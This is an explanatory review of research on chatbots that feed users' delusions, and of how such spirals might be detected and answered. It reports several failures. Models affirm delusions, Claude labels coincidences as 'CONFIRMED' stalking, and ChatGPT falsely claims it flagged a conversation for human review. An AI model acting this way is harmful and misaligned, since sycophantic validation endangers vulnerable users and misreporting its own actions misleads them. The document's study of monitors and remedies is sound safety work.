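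| What the model had before replying | Delusion confirmation (0–2) | Harm enablement (0–2) | Offers of help, delusional | Offers of help, distress only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.88 | 0.49 | 36% | 47% |
| Fixed safety instruction | 0.75 | 0.40 | 40% | 53% |
| Guidance only | 0.88 | 0.50 | 34% | 46% |
| Distress assessment | 0.83 | 0.45 | 38% | 58% |
| Distress assessment and guidance | 0.75 | 0.39 | 43% | 58% |
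| Delusion assessment | 0.66 | 0.38 | 39% | 47% |
| Delusion assessment and guidance | 0.60 | 0.33 | 45% | 58% |
| Summary of the conversation | 0.94 | 0.57 | 28% | 41% |

Assessing distress raised offers of help from 47% to 58% when distress was the user's only problem, but barely changed them when the user was delusional. An assessment that mentions only "moderate distress" can prompt the model to comfort the user, which it can do while treating the delusion as true.

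In one conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, a student who believed that the chatbot was conscious had not eaten for three days and described his body as a shell waiting for its next line. The model correctly noted moderate distress and recommended that the chatbot listen, validate his emotions and encourage him to seek help if necessary. But its reply called their connection real and told him not to worry about physical hunger. The recommendation never mentioned his belief about the chatbot, which was typical. Only 3.7% of the recommendations that followed a distress assessment in delusional conversations contained any term related to delusion.

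Summaries tended to make the model confirm delusions more often and offer help less often. The model condensed the conversation without evaluating it, so a summary of a delusional conversation repeated the delusion. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that the model was in effect restating the false belief in its own system prompt. The increase in delusion confirmation was small, and it was statistically significant only when they rescored the replies with a different judge. The fall in offers of help was significant with the original judge.

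Some products summarise conversations for practical reasons. Claude, for example, automatically summarises the earlier part of long chats for paying users who have code execution switched on, according to Anthropic's *Understand Claude error messages*. Nobody seems to have tested whether such summaries carry delusions into the rest of the conversation. If they do, a summary that records "the user believes the formula works" should be safer than one that records "the formula works".

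Giving the model the delusion assessment it had been missing, along with guidance on how to respond to it, reduced average delusion confirmation by about a third. In one example, a former teacher with a spiritual delusion wanted to take her mother out of a care facility against medical advice. Without an assessment, Qwen3-30B called her a "guardian of the unseen" and encouraged the plan. With an assessment and guidance, it acknowledged her love for her mother and urged her to talk to a mental health professional before doing anything irreversible.

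By that point in the second conversation, Qwen had been correctly identifying her delusion for twelve turns, but she still told it that "the ai confirmed what i already knew". Her script required her to escalate, so the improved scores measure only what the chatbot wrote, and her reply doesn't show that a real person would ignore a better chatbot.

In the best condition, replies in delusional conversations also became more dismissive of the user's emotions, from 0.49 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 2. Human annotators agreed much less about these emotional scores than about the safety scores, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

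Even in their best condition, the open models did much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did with no assessment. Those two models together averaged 0.03 for delusion confirmation and offered help in 98% of the last turns. A company that can switch to a better model would gain much more from switching than from adding checks to a poor one.

### How often the models misjudged the user

A delusion assessment is only useful if the model can recognise a delusion, and the four open models varied enormously in this.

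| Model | Delusional messages it missed | Other messages it called delusional |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 80% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 21% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 11% |

OLMo badly needed the check, but it would have triggered the right guidance for only about one in five delusional messages. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly identified delusions in most messages from people who were only distressed. Qwen usually recognised a delusion when asked, but without the question it had some of the worst delusion confirmation scores in the study, so a check could make a large difference for a model like that. The reported results average the four models, so they don't show whether Qwen gained the most.

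Aquilina and colleagues illustrate a false alarm with a woman who wanted sage smudging and lavender oil for her sick mother. Llama-3.1-8B classified the woman as having a spiritual delusion and recommended challenging it. The example is less clear than they suggest, because they describe her as wanting these remedies alongside the hospital's treatment, but in her message she wants them "instead" of the medicine. A chatbot should treat that as a concern without concluding that she is delusional.

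False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where few messages come from deluded users. If one message in a hundred did, Qwen's error rates, which were among the best of the four, would still produce almost four false alarms for each correct one. A developer might accept these false alarms if they only made replies slightly more careful, but not if they led the chatbot to tell healthy people that it was worried about their grip on reality.

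The experiment has other limits. The simulated user reacted to each reply, so conversations under different conditions gradually diverged, and the scores reflect both the check and the conversation that followed from it. The conversations also lasted only sixteen turns, while a spiral can last for weeks.

### Can reminders hold drift at a lower level?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, October 2025) proposes that a model's drift settles around a stable level, or equilibrium, which reminders can lower. If drift instead grows with every turn, an occasional reminder can only delay it.

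They measure drift as the distance between two models' predictions. At each turn, a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, read the same conversation, and each assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text. The distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Dongre and colleagues describe its change from one turn to the next with the formula

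*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*ₜ(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ.

Here *D*ₜ is the drift at turn *t*, *g*ₜ(*D*ₜ) is the model's systematic tendency to drift further or come back, *η*ₜ is limited random variation, and *δ*ₜ is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium is the level at which drift stays constant on average.

To estimate the level at which drift stops changing on average, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes between turns. For Llama-3.1-8B without reminders, the average change was 29.2 − 1.432*D*, where *D* is the current level of drift. This is zero when *D* is about 20.4. With reminders, the average change was 42.9 − 2.444*D*, which is zero when *D* is about 17.6, so reminders lowered the estimated level by about 14%.

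This example is weaker evidence than it looks. The fitted lines seem to come from runs of eight turns, which give only seven turn-to-turn changes each. The line with reminders also does not describe a stable equilibrium. If drift were 5 points above 17.6, the line would put it about 7 points below on the next turn and 10 points above on the one after, and the swings would keep growing. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although Dongre and colleagues describe the shift as consistently downward.

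Their other experiment is more convincing. Three models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight, and the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. Repeating a goal evidently helps a model keep to it, since average drift fell by 6 to 12% and a model judge's rating of how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

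But this evidence concerns lost task goals and doesn't bear directly on false beliefs. A chatbot that spends three weeks helping a user prove chronoarithmics is keeping to its task, and a reminder of the user's goal would only encourage it to continue. The measure could also miss a delusional spiral completely. If GPT-4.1 read the same delusional history and went along with it, the two models' predictions would be similar and the measured drift would be small. There is also no good reason to expect beliefs to be as stable, since in Chandra and colleagues' model a user who passes the tipping point tends to move further from the truth.

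### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

At least one widely used chatbot has a hidden reminder for long chats. In *System prompts*, Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", so the company might add reminders to the end of a user's message. Claude was to follow them if they were relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

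Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes the April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, which list the long-conversation reminder as one of six kinds of reminder and warning. Anthropic may send one when a message triggers a classifier or when the conversation meets some other condition. Reminders appear in the user's message, so a user could write a fake one. Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders will never reduce its restrictions, and to be cautious about supposedly official text that pushes it to act against its values.

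Users have complained about the reminder. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, an article for a design magazine, argues that it turns Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic. He is especially angry that users could see it, because this made them aware of being watched, and he thinks such safety measures should stay hidden. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, written in 2026 from the viewpoint of people with AI companions, reports that many users had begun to receive the reminders again and that the text is invisible to them.

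These complaints come from people who dislike the feature, and they aren't evidence of how often it caused trouble or whether it protected anyone. The objection to a sudden change of manner still seems fair. Someone who has spent two hours editing a novel with a friendly assistant will wonder what they did wrong when it turns suspicious. A reminder triggered only by a conversation's length will reach many such people. Hiding the reminder would spare them from reading it, but they would still notice the change in Claude's behaviour and have even less idea why.

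Anthropic has since changed some related wording. It told the older models to remain vigilant for "escalating detachment from reality", even when a conversation began harmlessly. It tells Opus 4.7 to watch for mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops, and not to count reasonable disagreement with Claude as detachment from reality. This is a sensible correction, since a user who contradicts the model may be right. Anthropic does not say whether the complaints prompted it.

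Outsiders can't fully check what Anthropic does now. For current models, its *System prompts* covers only the version of the core prompt used in some chats with web search turned off. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about part of its instructions, and it replied that this part came from a separate layer that Anthropic doesn't publish. A model's account of its own instructions isn't the best evidence, but this one fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

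Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reports that nobody, apparently including Anthropic, fully understood why Claude kept giving this advice.

### Timing, wording and who should check

A check that comes only after a conversation has become long may be too late. ChatGPT was flattering Brooks extravagantly within 36 messages. If premise acceptance does accumulate, a check should come when a user first makes an extraordinary claim, and again before an action that is hard to undo, such as selling a house or writing to a security agency. Before such an action, even a mistaken check would do little harm compared with what it might prevent. The experiments support this only indirectly, because neither the Harvard students nor Aquilina and colleagues compared the same check at different moments.

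It is also unclear whether reminders should stay in the context. Anthropic is testing a feature that lets developers add a hidden instruction that the model reads for only one turn. This stops reminders from piling up in the conversation. But the Harvard students' checks helped more as the conversation went on, possibly because earlier checks, or GPT-4o's more sober replies to them, remained in the context. A reminder that disappears after one turn might lose part of that effect.

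Aquilina and colleagues' results offer clearer guidance on wording. Guidance written without any assessment didn't help. A general instruction to be careful and guidance based on an assessment of distress both helped somewhat, but guidance based on an assessment of delusion helped most. The best prompt made the model name the belief and decide how to reply in light of it. Questions to the user should also be specific, and the transcript shouldn't be enough to answer them. Asking "Does this still seem right to you?" is likely to prompt another yes, whereas "Who has tested this without using our chat?" might have led Brooks to notice that nobody had.

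The model having the conversation is a doubtful choice to do the assessment, especially if it is as poor at recognising delusions as OLMo. A separate classifier could do it instead and pass its score to the model. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) explores this approach. A second system might be less likely to defend what the first one wrote, but if it reads only the transcript, it can't verify whether a program really cracked an encryption standard. To find out, someone has to run the program, search for the evidence or ask a person who would know.

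That is the main attraction of asking the user questions, but these simulations can't test it. Aquilina and colleagues instructed their simulated users never to correct what the chatbot said about itself, and to grow more distressed and more convinced on a set schedule. A real person might stop and think, or might be offended and leave. The closest evidence from real people is discouraging. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warning banners made people trust a sycophantic chatbot less without clearly changing what they believed. But the banners only told people to be wary. Asking someone to find an outside fact requires more of them, and researchers would need to test this with real users to learn how many do it.

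## How can escalating claims be detected across many turns?

A product can time a reality check well only if it detects that the conversation is escalating. A filter that evaluates each message separately can catch an explicit threat, but it tends to miss a false belief that grows in small steps.

Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders. In April 2025 he reportedly came to believe that he had reached a conscious being inside ChatGPT, and later that OpenAI had murdered it. When he wrote that he planned to "spill blood", ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage him. Then its safety filters took effect and it urged him to seek help. Police shot and killed him that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. The filters took effect only after he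 made the threat, when he already held the belief behind it.

Tests that use a single prompt also miss failures that emerge later in a conversation. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2026), Monperrus and Stenqvist point out that a chatbot may answer a first mention of suicidal thoughts well, then give way as the user keeps objecting to its safety messages. They favour stress-testing chatbots with repeated simulated challenges.

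### Adding up small signs

To catch gradual change, a monitor has to carry something forward from one message to the next. Suppose software scores each message from 0 to 10 for how extraordinary its claims are, and raises an alarm at 8. Ten messages that score 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7 will never set it off. A cumulative sum, a method that factories use to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment, would catch them:

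*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).

Here *x*ₜ is the latest score, *k* is an allowance for ordinary talk, and *S*ₜ is the running total, which can't fall below zero. With an allowance of 4, the totals are 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11, so an alarm set at 10 goes off at the eighth message. These numbers are illustrative. The same rule would flag a novelist after only five messages if each contained a scene that scored 6, so a practical monitor would also need a baseline for each user and more than one kind of sign.

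| Sign | In a spiral | A harmless case that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger claims | An idea becomes a discovery, then a danger to the world | A research project that is going well |
| Grandiosity | Only the user can prevent a disaster | A fantasy game with a chosen hero |
| Secrecy | The user hides the chats for fear that someone will steal the theory | An inventor preparing a patent |
| Withdrawal | The user avoids friends who doubt the theory | Someone who has just moved to a new city |
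| Hours of use | All-night sessions, several days in a row | A programmer with a deadline |
| The chatbot's agreement | Nearly every reply endorses the claim | A user who happens to be right |

The 28 codes that Moore and colleagues wrote for the logs of 19 harmed users cover most of this table. They include a user's expressions of isolation, a chatbot's claim to understand the user as nobody else does, and its dismissal of evidence against a favoured story. None covers secrecy, and hours of use would have to be calculated from timestamps. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, lists similar warning signs in the Harvard Gazette: thousands of messages, a belief that the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps talking to it by voice. He adds that these signs are often present when harm occurs but don't mean that it will.

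Moore and colleagues designed their codes to describe known cases, and they say that detecting delusional conversations was not their goal. Their checks show how hard detection would be. Two researchers read every message that the language model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones, even though the team had set a stricter cutoff for these codes than for most others. Role-play was a recurring source of confusion. The logs came from people in serious trouble, so a flag was much more likely to be right than it would be in ordinary conversations.

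A monitor also can't rely on users to mention a psychiatric history. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical center in which 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Many of them would have had no earlier diagnosis of psychosis to mention.

### The DelusionScore experiment

Shimgekar and colleagues ran the most direct test of turn-by-turn detection. In March 2026 they introduced DelusionScore, which rates from 0 to 1 how strongly a text resembles delusion-related writing. To build it, they took 1,500 posts from Reddit forums on subjects such as paranoia, hearing voices and depersonalisation (feeling detached from oneself), and 1,500 from forums on subjects such as cooking, home repair, engineering and physics. They used a standard language tool to turn each post into 384 numbers that represent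 its meaning. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that uses those numbers to estimate the probability that a post belongs to the first group, and took that probability as the score.

On the quarter of the posts held out for testing, the classifier found 88% of the delusion-related posts (its recall), and 94% of the posts it flagged were delusion-related (its precision).

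Next they used GPT-5-nano to simulate users. For each one, it received five old posts by a real Reddit user and imitated that person's style in replies of one to three sentences. Each simulated user talked to GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B for 34 turns. One group imitated people who had posted at least 100 times in the forums about unusual experiences. The other imitated people with no mental health posts, whom the researchers had matched to the first group on general writing style and activity.

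In the first group, the score rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three chatbots and averaged about 0.74. In the second group, it fell by about 0.013 per turn and averaged about 0.37. The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. The score cannot exceed 1, but a steady rise of 0.02 per turn around an average of 0.74 would end above that limit, so the score must have risen unevenly. The paper also gives slopes for eleven themes, such as surveillance and doubts about reality, and for each chatbot all eleven are smaller than the overall slope.

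The researchers then told the chatbot the score of the user's latest message and asked it to respond "accordingly". The prompt didn't explain what a high score meant or what to do about it. The trend reversed, with the score falling by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. In one example, a user believed that a site's moderators were secretly discussing and targeting him. Without the score, the chatbot called this alarming and asked what other patterns he had noticed. When given the score, it replied that it couldn't confirm what the moderators intended and offered to explain how moderation usually works.

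### Belief, or only topic and wording?

DelusionScore probably measures partly how closely a text resembles posts from particular forums. When two people read 100 of the Reddit posts and judged whether the language was delusion-related, their answers matched the forum labels 80% of the time. The classifier matched those labels about 93% of the time. If it had been detecting the same thing as the human readers, it should have matched the labels about as often as they did. It probably did better by also learning the forums' common subjects and vocabulary.

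Many people in those forums aren't deluded, either. Someone with depersonalisation typically feels that the world is unreal but knows that it's real. One of the other forums is about excessive daydreaming.

A user could sink into a scientific delusion while the classifier's score stayed low, and this error could be worse than a false alarm. The classifier learned to treat physics forums as normal, and Allan Brooks's messages about chronoarithmics would have read much like posts from one. The paper's example of a low-scoring text, at about 0.07, is technical and task-oriented.

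The reversal is also less impressive because the researchers measured it with the same score they had given the chatbot. A chatbot that reads "delusion score" in its instructions may steer the conversation towards neutral topics such as moderation rules. If the simulated user follows, the vocabulary changes and the score falls, even if nothing resembling a belief has changed. Shimgekar and colleagues partly answered this objection by having two people label whether delusion-related language fell in each of 100 conversations. Their labels matched the experimental condition 88% of the time, so human readers could see the change too. However, the labels still show only a change in language, and a simulated user has no beliefs to measure.

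The study also did not test constant or random scores, so it cannot show whether detection mattered or whether merely mentioning delusion to the chatbot was enough. Although the researchers plotted scores over 34 turns, the chatbot received only the score of the latest message. The experiment is therefore better evidence for repeated warnings than for tracking escalation.

### What OpenAI's own tools found in the Brooks transcripts

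A monitor can score the chatbot's messages instead of the user's. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for over-validation. He told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

Connecting the flags to the product could have been simple. If most of the last fifty replies were flagged, the product could have passed the conversation to another model, asked a person to review it, or suggested a new chat. Adler recommends gently nudging users to end long sessions and start new ones.

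But Adler ran the tools on a transcript already known to be delusional. To find out how unusual its flags were, someone would have to run the same tools on thousands of ordinary conversations from the same weeks, when ChatGPT was flattering many people. If half of those conversations had as many flags, the tools could not have singled out Brooks's. OpenAI could still have learned from the flags that its model needed fixing, which might have been more useful than identifying one conversation.

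Brooks's attempts to report his conversation suggest that detection wasn't the only weak point. Once he understood what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it. ChatGPT claimed to have submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that it could do neither. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. The second was a general message about chatbot errors that encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. Brooks had in effect flagged his own case, but after several emails he had no sign that anyone able to act on it had read his report.

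### Why a good detector is usually wrong

False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when one message in a hundred comes from a deluded user, and the real share is probably far lower. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, 70 of every 100,000 users would show such signs, and a detector with DelusionScore's recall of 88% would find 62 of them. The number of false alarms depends on the detector's specificity, the share of unaffected people it correctly leaves unflagged. Shimgekar and colleagues don't report this figure. Their balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, implies 98%, but their precision implies about 94% if the test posts were evenly split between the two groups.

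| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 62 | about 6,000 | 1% |
| 98% | 62 | about 2,000 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 62 | about 100 | 38% |

These figures are combined only for illustration. The recall and specificity come from single Reddit posts, while the 0.07% comes from ChatGPT users over a week. A real detector would have to judge people by many messages, so an alarm triggered by any single flagged message would perform far worse than the table suggests. If each of a healthy user's 50 messages in a week had an independent 2% chance of a false flag, 64% of healthy users would be flagged at least once.

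The 0.07% estimate is uncertain. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and that small differences in method can change its numbers a great deal. The estimate covers possible emergencies, and OpenAI classes isolated delusions as a less severe signal, so it might not include someone like Brooks. Still, the figure suggests that OpenAI's method has a much lower false positive rate than DelusionScore, because a method that wrongly flagged 2% of users could not produce a total of 0.07% unless OpenAI corrected for the errors afterwards.

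Requiring repeated flags helps a lot if the errors are independent. Suppose the detector with 98% specificity rechecks everyone it flagged. It would flag about 54 of the 62 true cases again, but only 40 of the 2,000 false ones, so more than half of the remaining flags would be correct. After a third check, nearly all of them would be.

Flags from one person are not independent, because the novelist will write about conspiracies next week too. Suppose that half of the 2,000 false flags come from people like this, who set off the detector every time, and that the rest are due to chance. After the second check, slightly more than 1,000 false flags remain alongside the 54 true ones, so only about one flag in twenty is right. A third check hardly changes this. Misses repeat as well, since a detector that mistakes a false theory for ordinary physics once will probably do so again.

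*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a language model that reads a whole dialogue for signs of one-sided emotional attachment. The model evaluates the dialogue five times and flags it depending on how many evaluations agree. Repeating the evaluation reduces random errors but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes consistently. The system sometimes flagged a dialogue from the user's first message. But the test used only 30 dialogues, all written by Claude, and 30 is far too few to measure a false alarm rate of one or two percent.

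Different kinds of evidence should help a detector more than repeated evidence of one kind. A novelist may write about persecution every day for a year without losing sleep or drafting letters to a security agency. A change from the user's earlier scores is also informative, because the novelist's scores were always high and Brooks's would have risen within days. Nobody seems to have published a test on real users of a detector that combines these signals.

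### What Anthropic found in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for several kinds of risk. One was reality distortion potential, meaning the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs.

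Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for Claude's replies to mislead someone as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048% they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, for instance by acting on it. The first figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, because OpenAI counted users who might be ill rather than conversations with potentially misleading replies. The "severe" level used by Sharma and colleagues includes fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions.

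In most groups of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the distortion intensified as the conversation went on. In one group of the worst conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organised stalking over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it affirmed that users were prophets or divine beings. Claude most often distorted reality by validating what users already believed, and rarely by inventing claims outright. Users seldom tested the claims against reality.

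The finding about escalation matters most for detection, but the method is indirect. Opus 4.5 judged how conversations progressed by reading summaries of groups of similar conversations, without measuring the change turn by turn. The validation of its ratings is also weaker than it sounds. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's, but random guessing on a four-level scale would achieve that more than 60% of the time, and rating a severe case as moderate counts as a success. The first screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

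User feedback would not have revealed these distortions. Conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Most of these users said they still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. A company that waits for complaints will hear mainly from people who have already recovered, as Brooks had when he wrote to OpenAI.

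### What companies do with a flag

By October 2025, OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and reminding users to take breaks in long sessions. Routing suits a weak signal because a false alarm does little more than change which model the user is talking to. OpenAI's account doesn't include the router's error rates or how much of a conversation it uses. Anthropic's hidden reminders also do little harm when triggered by mistake, apart from the complaints they have drawn.

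Human review costs much more. Moore and colleagues note that in August 2025 OpenAI said it sends conversations to human reviewers when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. Brooks's theory would not have met that condition. Including cases like his would be difficult, because at ChatGPT's size the example detector with 98% specificity would wrongly flag about 16 million people a week. Reviewers would also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to people in distress were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

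Outsiders can't judge how well these systems work from company summaries. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nothing bad happened. Researchers can use logs from people who came to harm to estimate how many spirals a monitor would catch, but they need ordinary and borderline conversations to estimate how many healthy people it would disturb.

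### The privacy cost

Detecting a spiral that spans several chats requires keeping a record of how a person's thinking has changed. Sharma and colleagues avoided keeping such records by examining each conversation separately and reporting only group summaries. This protected users, but the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. A person who developed a delusion over fifty short chats might appear in their data as fifty mild cases.

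Shimgekar and colleagues consider a delusion score close to health data. They think companies should ask for consent and tell users what they infer and how they use it, and they warn that advertisers could use these scores to target vulnerable people. Inaccurate scores can also do harm, and a person whose file wrongly suggests psychosis may never learn that the file exists.

Some designs would collect less data. A product could keep a running total, such as the cumulative sum, without the messages behind it, and delete the total when the user deletes the chat. It could also monitor mainly the chatbot's behaviour, as the tools Adler used did. If a record shows that ChatGPT endorsed extraordinary claims in 45 of its last 50 replies, it is mainly evidence of a faulty product, and the company can act on it without deciding whether the user is ill. The record would still reveal something about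 the user, because the replies echo the user's claims, and this approach would miss people whose beliefs escalate even though the chatbot does not endorse them. But it is the better place to start, because a false alarm leads to a more careful chatbot rather than a mistaken judgement about someone's mind.

Deciding whether to disclose monitoring is harder when users already believe that someone is watching them. Telling them that software scores their messages and that a stranger may read those messages could strengthen the belief, but hiding the monitoring would make the belief partly true.

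## How should a chatbot respond to an implausible claim?

Suppose a user writes, "The cars on my street are parked in a different order every morning. My neighbours use them to signal to each other about me. I've kept a log for eleven days and I've hardly slept. You can see the pattern, can't you?" Even if a monitor flags this message, the chatbot still has to answer it.

| Kind of reply | Example | Problem or advantage |
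|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "Eleven days is a lot for a coincidence. What else have you noticed?" | Supports the belief and sends her to look for more signs |
| Blunt contradiction | "There is no pattern. You're being paranoid." | Probably right about the cars, but gives no reason and insults her |
| Safety advice from within the belief | "Don't confront them yet. Get some sleep so you're alert for the next signal." | Sensible advice that makes sleep part of the plot |
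| Concern without endorsement | "Eleven days of this with hardly any sleep sounds exhausting. I don't see a signal in what you've described, because parked cars change places whenever people come home at different times. Do you feel safe tonight? Is there someone you trust who could come over?" | Answers her question, gives a reason and brings in another person |

### Concern without collusion

The last reply shows non-collusive empathy, which means taking someone's distress seriously without endorsing the belief behind it. In medical writing, collusion can mean an unspoken agreement between clinician and patient to avoid a painful subject such as the prognosis, according to *Focus on the blind spots of clinician-patient interactions*. A clinician would collude with a delusion by going along with it to avoid conflict.

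*Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* (González-Rodríguez and Seeman, 2020) reviews the clinical advice on talking to people with fixed delusions. The advice is to ask about the details of the belief, respond to the emotions instead of the logic, and find out whether the person might act on it. If a patient accuses a nurse of theft, the clinician can say how upsetting it is to lose something without agreeing that the nurse took it. González-Rodríguez and Seeman consider it always futile to argue about whether a delusion is true, but they also reject pretending to agree.

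The evidence for this advice is thin. González-Rodríguez and Seeman cite recordings of five psychiatrists talking with 14 hospital patients, who often became defensive when a psychiatrist challenged their logic. The recordings don't show that the patients would have recovered sooner without the challenge. González-Rodríguez and Seeman say the recommendations have support only from individual patients and families and need rigorous trials. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin gives similar advice to friends and relatives in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. He suggests that they be nonjudgmental without encouraging the belief, and that they propose breaks from the chatbot.

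A chatbot can easily follow the advice to ask about sleep before discussing evidence, but staying neutral is harder. When a patient asks "Do you believe me?", González-Rodríguez and Seeman suggest answering, "I can certainly see your distress." A user who has heard for two weeks that she is right would probably take that as more agreement. If the chatbot helped build the belief, it should say plainly that its earlier replies were wrong.

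The clinical advice also concerns people whose beliefs have already become fixed, whereas Allan Brooks was still asking whether his theory was real. He gave it up the day Gemini told him it almost certainly wasn't. When a user sincerely asks whether a belief is true, a chatbot should give her a direct answer and a reason for it. If she rejects the answer, the chatbot can stop arguing and return to how she is coping.

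Clinicians can watch a patient's face, arrange another appointment and, in an emergency, send the patient to hospital. A chatbot can do none of this, so it should suggest that the user talk to other people earlier than a clinician would need to.

### Can a conversation weaken a false belief?

Experiments on conspiracy theories give more hope that argument can change beliefs than the clinical literature does. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to change participants' minds. A control group discussed something unrelated.

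The conversations took about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 27.4% of participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of controls. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The effect had not measurably faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months.

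The study's basic finding looks sound, although *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers report that the corrected results match the original ones in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. In September they deposited a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Its main analyses cover 2,044 believers instead of the original 2,190 and still show a reduction in belief of about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in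 two independent experiments.

To find out what made the conversations work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original design | 10.9 |
| Chatbot informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
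| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

The effect clearly weakened only when the facts and reasoning were removed. Without them, the chatbot used stories and appeals to feeling. The informing version built much less rapport than the original but worked about as well. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so rapport may still help a little. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's belief had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect.

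Merely telling people that their belief is a dangerous conspiracy does little to weaken it. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 people who believed such a theory. Some discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some only read that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy, and others had an unrelated chat. The discussion lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and 9.3 points more than the label, so the label lowered belief by only about 4 points more than the unrelated chat. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing blunt contradiction.

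About half of each participant's immediate change remained a month later, so the effect was less durable than the 2024 result. The discussion was somewhat less effective for the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic conspiracies in general.

The information may matter more than who delivers it. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people who discussed a misconception with an AI held it less strongly after ten days than people who read a textbook. After two months, the gap was about 8 points and no longer statistically reliable, but both groups still held the misconception less strongly than people who had a neutral AI chat.

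Facts are harder to supply when little is known about an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than unrelated chats did, about half the effect on older theories. They also lowered belief more than a static list of the known facts did.

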